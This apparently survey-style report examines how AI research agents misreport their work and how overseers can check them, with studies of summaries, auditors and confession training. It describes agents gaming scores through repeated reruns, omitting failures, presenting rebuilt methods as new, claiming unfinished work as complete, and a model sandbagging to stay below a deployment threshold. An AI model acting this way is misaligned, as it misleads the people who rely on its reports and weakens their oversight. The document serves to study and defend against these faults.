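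### Picking the best of several reruns

When the InnovationEval agents struggled to make progress, they started repeating nearly identical training runs. Luck could then make a useless method look like an improvement, as with the best of 200 runs in the example project. The improvement that Fable 5 claimed came from this kind of luck.

Owen and Bye found passages in both transcripts where the agent noted that the reruns would falsely inflate its score, then went ahead with them. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's report did not mention them.

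Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. An agent that has run out of ideas but still has GPU hours can always raise its best score by trying again. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no single number to raise, which may be why Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of the agents hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Before the runs, seven of the eleven collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agent would cherry-pick results or do something similar. The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*), so it probably would have noticed widespread cherry-picking.

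Agents can also resist the temptation to improve their scores. In one of the transcripts that Lee and colleagues published, an agent noticed that changing a setting would reduce its error by about 7% and move three results past a target. It kept the value it had fixed beforehand and reported the better one separately, explaining that choosing the setting by its effect on the test would defeat the purpose of the study. But in 23 of the 135 papers, the judge found that the agent had used data reserved for the final test while it was still developing its method.

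### Failures that go unmentioned

The two InnovationEval reports described their methods in detail but did not mention that the methods did very little. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a director who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong.

It is hard to say how often agents omit failures. Lee and colleagues required a record of attempted work along with other files, such as a dated plan and a training log for each repetition. Of the 135 submissions, 128 did not fully meet this requirement, but that count includes ordinary missing paperwork as well as unreported failures. Either kind of gap makes it harder for a reader to find out what else the agent tried.

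In one transcript, an agent discovered its own omission while developing a way to choose which measurements to take in an automated laboratory. It had already announced that its checks were passing when it broke down the errors by number of measurements and found that its method was the worst of five when measurements were few. With 50 measurements, its error was 2,085%, against 331% for an established method. It beat the two published methods only with 200 or more measurements. The agent added the bad figures and wrote that reporting only the result for 1,000 measurements would have been "exactly the selective reporting the contract forbids". It seems to have left the figures out at first because it had never looked at them, and an explicit rule helped once it did.

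The agents in the shadow evaluations were open about failure. They started with ambitious claims and withdrew them as the evidence came in, and in the completion reports they submitted at the original deadline, they admitted that their own AI reviewer would still reject the papers. But they rejected good ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and then presented the failures as substantive findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on changing data, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few signals from inside the model without success.

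Such a report could badly mislead a director, who may read "this approach does not work" and end a line of research that the agents barely tested. The economic argument for checking reports of failure less often is about whether the sender has a motive to lie, so it doesn't help when the sender honestly reports a weak test. A report of failure should therefore include the size of the test and the smallest effect it could have detected.

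The same agents gave too much weight to favourable reviews. They could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewer of their own. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, but the other two were much less favourable, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. Both agents still cited the favourable verdict as important context in their final reports. They also responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of fixing the problem, until one reviewer, David Africa, found the paper "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". A director with two hours per quarter gets limited use from full disclosure if the main failure is somewhere in forty lines of qualifications.

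### Old methods presented as new

Fable 5 and Sol barely acknowledged existing work in their InnovationEval reports, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO and deriving its method from that. Its report did not mention SDPO, although the agent had searched its starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

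These transcripts are good evidence that the agents knew where their ideas came from, but weaker evidence that they meant to hide it, because an agent can reuse a method without considering whether to credit it.

Trehan and Chopra saw cruder exaggeration from their coding agent, which would describe its work as "the first ever paper" in a field or claim "seminal contributions" regardless of the results. People had to go through the text with it to tone down the claims. Trehan and Chopra suspect this comes from training, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful and may teach them to interpret everything positively. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

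A run log does little to prevent exaggerated claims of novelty, since every entry can be accurate even if the idea is ten years old. If the director in the example project wants to publish the method from run 143, someone who knows the literature has to check whether it is new. Requiring the agent to list the closest earlier methods would at least give that person somewhere to start.

### Plans reported as results

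The judge in Lee and colleagues' experiment found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 papers. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 90 the paper did not match its code. A single paper could have all three faults. The team read a random sample of 64 transcripts to find out how this happened. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently, for example by treating a partial check as proof that it had finished.

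For example, Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch program included them at only one. It then built a completion check from the launch program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never been scheduled. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews. Nothing suggests that the agent knew about the missing runs. An independent list of planned runs, written before the work began, would have exposed the gap.

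Another case is harder to classify. Opus 4.8 wrote in its project log that each of its main methods had ten repetitions on all five test problems, although it had already counted only one repetition for the simplest method. That method measures points on a fixed grid and gives the same answer every time, so the agent had decided early on that one run was enough. The decision made scientific sense, but the log entry was false, and a reader who relied on it would not have known that the agent had changed the plan.

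In 21 of the 64 transcripts, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote the shortfall down or carried on instead of fixing it. For someone who rarely reviews the work, a shortfall that the agent writes down is much less dangerous than one it does not notice.

When Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, those that took longer were no more likely to pass the items in the integrity check. Trehan and Chopra tried to keep plans separate from results in the coding agent's records. They told the agent to end each session by recording completed work, decisions and changed files, to leave out next steps, and never to overwrite or summarise earlier records. They did not measure the effect.

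### Summaries built on earlier summaries

In the four attempts that Trehan and Chopra describe, agents declared success despite obvious failures in the results. This happened because the agent evaluating an experiment relied on report files written during the experiment and did not examine the raw logs. Those files emphasised whatever looked positive, and the evaluation repeated that emphasis.

An agent in this position may not have detected any problem, because the evidence of failure is in a file it never opened. The same thing would happen in the example project if the agent that summarises everyone's notes took "run 143 is a clear improvement" from one of them. Trehan and Chopra recommend basing the evaluation on raw logs, statistics and original outputs, using either ordinary software or an AI evaluator strictly instructed to look at those and ignore the summaries.

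Kirgis and colleagues found some evidence that such instructions work. Their main agents delegated tasks to subagents, and the logs contain five cases in which a subagent made up or misrepresented results. The main agents had been told to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers. Five cases are too few to estimate how many a main agent would miss over a year of work.

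Corrections can also miss other copies of the same claim. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5 corrected an outdated claim in its paper and later found the same claim, reworded, in another section. Its automatic check for outdated figures looked for digits and missed a number written as a word. If a finding passes through a note, a weekly summary and a slide, anyone who corrects the note also has to find every later version. A link from each copy to the run behind it would make this easier.

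### Deception, confusion or imitation

Researchers disagree about how to describe this behaviour. Owen and Bye suspect reward hacking in the reruns but say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Lee and colleagues call the 114 failing papers "not honest", but their notes on individual transcripts are milder. For instance, they describe Opus 4.8's single grid run as a gap in verification and say it is not evidence that the reported runs were fictitious. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, though some of their collaborators thought settling early for a negative result came close to it.

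The main evidence for deception comes from the reruns, where the agents knew that a practice was misleading, did it anyway and said little or nothing about it. But an agent may have written the sentence about fishing for checkpoints long before it wrote the report. Agents on long projects have to condense their earlier work to fit it into working memory, and they lose information in the process. Those in the shadow evaluations acknowledged explicit rules and later ignored them, and Trehan and Chopra's writing agent forgot to consult the project's earliest files. To distinguish concealment from forgetting, researchers would need to know what was still in the agent's working memory when it wrote the report.

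Confusion is the better explanation for Fable 5's completion check, which misled the agent as much as it would have misled a reader. But confusion alone should produce errors in both directions, and the errors in these reports mostly make the work look better or more complete than it was. An agent that stops checking as soon as it gets a good result would produce that pattern without intending to deceive.

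The third explanation is that agents imitate what they have read. Published papers seldom describe failed attempts. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who point out that the mathematical literature does not systematically record why an obvious strategy fails. People who build research agents do not disclose much more. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Imitation could account for missing failures and grand claims of novelty. It accounts less well for a number that contradicts the log, or for the agents in the shadow evaluations, which readily wrote papers about negative results.

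The best design for a report depends on why agents leave out failures. If they do so because published papers do, a template with a required section on failed runs may solve much of the problem. If they are confused, they would fill in the template wrongly. Software could then compare the plan with the run log for them, and a second agent could check the text against the raw results. If they are deceptive, they would fill in the template falsely wherever they expected no check, so the director would need a log that they cannot alter and checks that they cannot predict.

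The causes probably differ from one fault to another, and no experiment has yet separated them. A director can still take some precautions without knowing the cause. For example, software that copies the full number of runs from the run log into the report would have exposed the InnovationEval reruns whether the agents were cheating, confused or following convention.

### Better reporting from newer models

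The counts from Lee and colleagues differ greatly between agents. Each figure in the table is a number of papers out of 15.

| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Numbers contradicted the evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
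| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Opus 5.5 did far better than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was not steady, since Opus 5 had slightly more papers with contradicted numbers and false claims than Opus 4.8. A paper failed the check if it failed even one item. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, Astra passed on 13 papers, Sol and Opus 5.5 passed on 9 each, and the other six agents still passed on none.

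The judge was GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the best results, so it may have been lenient towards its own work. Scientists who read some of the papers agreed with the judge on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but that comparison didn't cover the judge's verdicts on integrity or any papers by Astra. Still, favouritism towards Astra's own papers can't explain the large difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

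Astra was also the agent that rebuilt SDPO without mentioning it, so its account of where its method came from was seriously incomplete. In the other experiment, its numbers were nearly always sound. One possible reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues' instructions spelled out how agents should report their work. Even at Astra's rate of 4 failures in 15, a director who read one such paper a quarter would see about one paper a year with an integrity fault.

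### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models directly to admit what they did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives its normal answer and then, on request, a second output called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including implicit ones, reports whether it followed each, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps its reward for cheating and gets another for admitting it. This goes further than penalising admitted errors less severely, because admitting an error brings no penalty at all.

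OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those with no violation. The share of violations it left unconfessed therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

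In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the model might not learn to lie in the confession too. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model will learn the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but the model can support an honest admission by pointing to the trick, which is easy to verify. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a lie.

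An experiment supports this reasoning. OpenAI trained the model on writing tasks that required exact sentence lengths, such as a letter alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and scored its answers with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly every failure.

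Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say plainly that it had not followed an instruction, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. This may reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty. Confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which would matter more to a director. It was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment.

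Most failures to confess occurred when the model was confused and did not realise its mistake. Confessions therefore seem promising for detecting deliberate reruns, but much less so for detecting a faulty completion check. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may not confess "to questions we did not know to ask for". A company could start with the faults already observed and ask each agent how many times it repeated a run, which planned experiments it skipped and which earlier methods it used.

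Confessions are harder to use in long projects because each one covers only the model's own last answer. An agent that summarises other agents' notes cannot report reruns it never saw. Each agent would have to write its own confession, and the confessions would have to reach the director without another agent condensing them first. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and has tested it only on a small scale.

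Asking untrained models about their general habits is not a good substitute. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in various situations with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04 when the models answered directly, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still low. Asking about a particular finished run is more useful because someone can check the answer against the log.

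Confession training changes the same model that does the work, so it could in principle make the model worse at its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this risk by handling honest reporting in a small add-on that stays inactive while the model works.

Models also sometimes confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about behaviours that nobody had trained into them. The older Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of these behaviours, including inventing citations, in answer to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. A director who treated every confession as proven would sometimes throw out sound work, so confessions need checking against the run log, as claims of success do.

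## Experiments on what summaries lose and reviewers catch

A principal can misunderstand an agent's accurate note because a language model has often shortened it before the principal reads it. Researchers have measured what these summaries lose and how often the loss changes a decision. They have also tested whether reviewers can find faults in AI-run research with and without the records behind the report.

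### From one result to a general truth

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can claim more than its source. It can present a result from one sample as a fact about a whole category, change the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation. One source reported that two doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

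DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Summaries by Claude models did not generalise significantly more than their sources. A change of tense was enough to count as overgeneralising, so many of these summaries may have done little harm. Still, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined specialists' summaries of 100 medical articles, written for other doctors. These did not generalise significantly more than the articles did, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

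Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, overgeneralising in 8 of 100 summaries with that instruction and 14 without it.

In the example project, a summary could turn the note on run 143 into "changing the learning speed improves accuracy", a claim about training in general that is based on only one run and one set of questions. Another model later in the reporting chain may then overrate that claim. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated scientific conclusions, including broad statements like this one, higher than both laypeople and experts did.

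The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, but current ones have a similar fault. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for anything that qualified or contradicted it. An AI judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially overstated. Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, against 45% to 54% for Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages are rough, because when a person scored a sample using the same rules, only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more also got 3 or more from the person.

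One recurring error was to combine separate findings into an untested conclusion. If one change gained 2.4 points in run 143 and a different change gained 2.0 in another run, a summary might give the gain from using both as more than four points, although no run had combined them.

The agents often cited documents they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both relied on excerpts from the search results for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues tried giving the agents the full documents and, separately, telling them to match their claims to the evidence. Neither change alone helped Luna much, but the instructions alone moderately improved Sonnet 5's results. With both changes, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. This result is more encouraging than the one from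 2025, when an instruction backfired, but either the newer models or the more specific instructions could explain the difference.

### Decisions based on a summary

An overstated sentence matters to a principal if it changes what they decide. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested this with 300 management discussions of results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from the 100 largest US companies. GPT-5.4 mini shortened each document to a list of points about 4% as long. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad, once from the full document and once from the summary.

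Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the team also measured how often a model's judgement changed when it reread the full document. The table shows the share of judgements that differed from the original, averaged over the two models.

| | Full document read again | Ordinary summary | Summary told to keep caveats and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filings | 7.0% | 31.5% | 21.2% |
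| Calls with investors | 5.7% | 24.9% | 22.1% |

Gemini was the less consistent of the two. When it simply repeated the task, it changed its judgement about 11% of the time for filings and 9% for calls, according to the investment strategist Joachim Klement (Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*). With summaries, it changed its judgement 33.0% and 23.9% of the time, so summarising changed far more decisions than chance did. Even when the summaries had up to 40 points instead of 20, Gemini changed its judgement much more often than when it simply repeated the task.

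To find out why, Hoyoung Lee and colleagues split the filings into individual facts and sorted them into headline results, context (such as caveats and comparisons) and routine text. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When the team put the missing context back into summaries that had changed a judgement, the model returned to its original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. Missing context therefore explains some of the changed judgements, but probably not most of them. Summaries of the same document by two different models also led to different judgements about a quarter of the time.

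A summary that changes a decision can improve it. In a commercial product that forecasts share prices, forecasts from ordinary summaries were less accurate than forecasts from the full documents. But when an AI agent compared summaries by different models with the original and kept the best-supported one, the forecasts were 8.3% more accurate than with the full documents. A good summary can evidently remove distractions. The experiment also used models as decision-makers, whereas a director of research might notice a missing caveat or ask about it. In the example project, a summariser would probably drop the context "the best of 200 runs" from a sentence about run 143.

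A model can lose information even when it works from its own notes. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged a company from notes it had made on each part of a filing. A particular disclosure no longer influenced the judgement, even when the filing was short enough to fit into a single part. The disclosure regained its influence when the model kept the whole filing in view and answered a direct question about it before deciding. A director who uses an AI assistant to read a quarterly report could similarly give the assistant the agents' original notes and ask "How many runs did they try?" before asking whether to continue.

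### Faults that the finished paper hides

The original notes and logs also help a reviewer find faults that predate any summary. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write a paper about it. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. A hidden rule accepts or rejects a row of coloured shapes, and the system has to develop a method for learning the rule from examples. They tested the systems for four faults.

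The researchers first tested whether the systems preferred easy tests. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, whose names gave no clue to their difficulty. When the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it saw no scores. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its selections.

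To test whether the systems looked at the test answers, the team made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. A method that did not use them should then score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs after making up its own dataset or using only part of the one provided. Its papers sometimes omitted this.

The team also gave the systems two equally valid measures of success and set up the task so that the two gave conflicting results. The systems did not favour the measure that made their results look better, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures.

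The clearest fault was choosing experiments by their final test scores, which researchers are not supposed to use until the method is final. Both systems have a step that picks the most promising of several experiments. The team gave this step five experiments, then reversed their test scores so that the one with the worst results during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the reversal but picked it in 49% of trials afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Selecting experiments this way inflates the reported score, as reporting the best of 200 runs does.

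Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults as an auditor. For each fault, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault, first with only the paper and then with the logs and code as well. The second and third columns below show how many faulty projects it caught, and the last two show how many sound projects it wrongly flagged.

| Fault | Caught, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, paper only | False alarms, with logs and code |
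|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Using test data in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Choosing flattering measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with logs and code as well. It had particular trouble detecting selective reporting from the paper alone. A paper that describes one experiment may contain no evidence that others were run.

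The team planted some of the faults by editing the code and logs by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than naturally occurring ones. The experiment also does not separate the value of the logs from that of the code. Still, the auditor improved on all four faults, which is strong evidence against relying on the finished paper.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

A reviewer who only checks whether each number in a report appears in the files will miss most of the errors that agents make. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in *Into the Unknown*, the experiment in which 114 of 135 agent-written papers failed an integrity check. Of these numbers, 45 were not results but things like settings. The researchers traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result and could not support the remaining 53.

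Of those 53 numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The team estimates that share at 81% after adjusting for how it chose the sample. The other six numbers had no source in the files, but the agents didn't necessarily invent them, because an agent may calculate a number and never save it.

In one paper, the agent credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline run. In another, it gave the result of a single run as the average of three. A third reported that a method multiplied a quantum computing cost by 1.57, but the matching entry in the files was a time of 1.57 seconds. Suppose the agents in the example project repeated run 143 ten times and reported 72.4%, the original score, as the average of the repeats. Anyone who searched the run log for 72.4 would find it and might conclude the report was correct.

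A search for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A reviewer needs the number's *provenance*, the link from a reported number to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote software that looks for this link in five steps, without using a language model.

1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent from the paper, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, these are the row label, the column heading and the caption. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and dates, and numbers with only one significant digit.
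2. It collects the numbers in the result files, with their labels. It leaves out the agent's own prose and code, since a number in a note is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. For each number in the paper, it finds the results that round to the same value. It ignores large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words around the number match the label of each result, and keeps the best score. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(A × B), where A is the number of different words in the two texts together and B is the number in the paper's text. The best score must be at least 0.12.
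5. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, numbers slightly different from the real one. For 72.4 these would be 72.2, 72.6, 72.0 and so on, up to a point away. It certifies the real number only if its score beats those of all the decoys.

Suppose the report says "run 143 reached a test accuracy of 72.4%", and the log contains that value under the label "run 143 test accuracy". Five words in the sentence count: "run", "143", "reached", "test" and "accuracy". Four of them are also in the label, and the two texts together have five different words, so the match score is 4 ÷ √(5 × 5), or 0.8. One decoy, 71.4, is the test accuracy of run 88. The sentence shares only three words with that label, for a match score of about 0.55, so the software can certify 72.4.

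If the agents instead write "the new method reached a test accuracy of 72.4%", the sentence shares only the words "test" and "accuracy" with each label, so both labels score about 0.34. The software can't match the sentence to one run, so it does not certify the number. The agents could avoid this by naming the run.

### Why an unverified number may be right

The software certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and people had traced 78 of those 85 to the right result, a precision of 92%. It certified only about 23% of all the results in the papers, after adjustment for the sampling.

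Most of the numbers the software did not certify were correct. People could trace 57% of them in one sample and 72% in another. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 correct numbers that the software had missed. In 13 cases it found the right result but the match scored slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers. In 18, a different entry matched the words better, and in the remaining six the decoys matched equally well. A director who treated "not verified" as "false" would reject more correct numbers than incorrect ones. It makes more sense to have a person check the unverified numbers, starting with any that affect the decision.

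An AI verifier has the opposite weakness. When the team gave Opus 5.5 the same text and the three best-matching results for each number, it recognised 95% of the correct numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the software accepted 7. Among the numbers the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were correct. A company could therefore let the software certify what it can and use a language model to sort the rest for human review.

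The human labels are also somewhat uncertain. When the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 15 labels stayed the same. The other five all moved towards "wrong source", so the original count of misattributed numbers may be too low.

The software's results on 99 of the papers complicate the apparent progress of newer models. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although the experiment's AI judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge ran only two or three tests per paper of whether numbers could be traced. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline numbers carefully and the others less so. This possibility gives a principal reason to have someone check a few numbers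 from the body of a report as well as the headline numbers.

### The limits of AI reviewers

According to Luo and colleagues, many AI reviewing tools read only the finished manuscript and not the data, which is also mostly true of human reviewers at journals and conferences. One such tool recommended accepting early drafts from the shadow evaluations, but human experts rejected the final papers. An approving AI review attached to a quarterly report is weak evidence unless it lists the records the reviewer examined.

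AI reviewers with access to the files can still disagree. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers with the same instructions and criteria as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity where Astra had passed 6, and they gave the same verdict on 22. Both judges found the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest by a wide margin, which makes it less likely that Astra was merely favouring its own company's models. But the pass rate depends on the judge, so a company that changes its AI reviewer between two quarters can't safely compare the results.

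False alarms are a more practical problem for someone who reviews only rarely. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, half the projects had the fault. If only 20 of 200 projects had it, an auditor with the same error rates would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag 54 of the other 180. At 20 minutes per flag, a person would need about 23 hours to check them all, including 18 hours on projects without the fault.

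Newer auditors catch more but still have this problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models reading agents' logs caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging, all of it in artificial examples. They caught about 98% of reward hacking, but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. A reviewer who keeps checking flags and finding nothing may start to dismiss them.

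An honest failure can look much like cheating, since in both cases the method does not do what it should. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares AI monitors that see only an agent's final report with monitors that also see the full log of its actions. It finds that more capable monitors are better at telling honest failure from cheating, so using a stronger model to review the flags from a cheaper one might save people some time. A company could also require every flag to quote the log entry behind it, so that a person can dismiss a mistaken flag in a minute or two.

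Reviewers can miss deliberate sabotage even when they have complete records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human and AI auditors with full research transcripts each found only about half of the planted faults.

### Which records to send with the report

A report should come with at least the complete run log and the code and settings that the agents used. The director does not have to read these, but whoever checks the report needs access to them. Without them, the auditor in Luo and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance. The agents must not be able to edit the log.

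The report should label each number with its run and what it is, for instance "average of runs 201 to 210". The label adds a few words, and it would let a reader notice that 72.4% was the score of run 143 and not the average of the repeats. When agents calculate a number while writing, they should also save it in a file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read some of the uncertified numbers in Opus 5.5's papers and found that several had been calculated during the writing and were not in any file.

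The checking software finished on only 102 of the 135 papers, mostly because the other papers' result files were too large to process within its time or storage limits. Agents should therefore put the final results in a small, clearly labelled file, separate from the raw data, so that projects with very large logs don't escape checking.

Any summary of the agents' notes should have the original notes attached and should state the main caveat in the same sentence as the number it qualifies. For example, "Run 143 scored 72.4%, the best of 200 runs" is harder to shorten misleadingly than a report that gives the score on page one and the number of runs in an appendix.

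None of these records can show that an experiment was worth doing or soundly designed. The software would certify 72.4% even if the test questions had leaked into the training data, so someone who understands the research still has to read the code.

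## How AI research is supervised in practice

The researchers who set an agent to work are best placed to read its code. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how their researchers use agents, and outside groups studied agents reviewing each other's papers and scientists checking agents' work in a biology laboratory. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who deal with agents every day, or agents that check other agents. Hardly anyone has observed people who review agents' work only once a month or once a quarter, so the lessons for them are mostly inferred.

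### What agents finish without help

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published its second account of how agents are changing its research. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent two hours a day checking them would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent activity. Running time is a poor measure of output, though, because it includes any time agents spend stuck in loops.

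OpenAI groups tasks by how long it estimates they would take a person. On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the increase could come from people learning which tasks agents are good at.

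The type of task affects agents' success at least as much as its length does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. At the 79% rate, agents monitoring the example project's 200 runs would fail or need help on about 42. The director would want to know how often somebody stepped in and how often nobody noticed a failure.

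These rates are probably least informative about the work a principal relies on most heavily. In its September account, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. It is much easier to establish whether a repaired program runs than whether an agent chose the right explanation for a surprising score. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, but the company was evaluating itself in both accounts.

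Over the six months before the September account, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A reader of the finished report usually can't see this. If a supervising researcher rescued run 143 three times and the report credits the agents, the director may decide the next project needs less supervision. The report could avoid this by listing the interventions and what each one corrected.

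Some informal supervision is also disappearing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI thinks this is because agents are good at troubleshooting, which is plausible. But a team might also learn during office hours that several people have the same problem, and the team may miss that pattern if agents fix each case separately.

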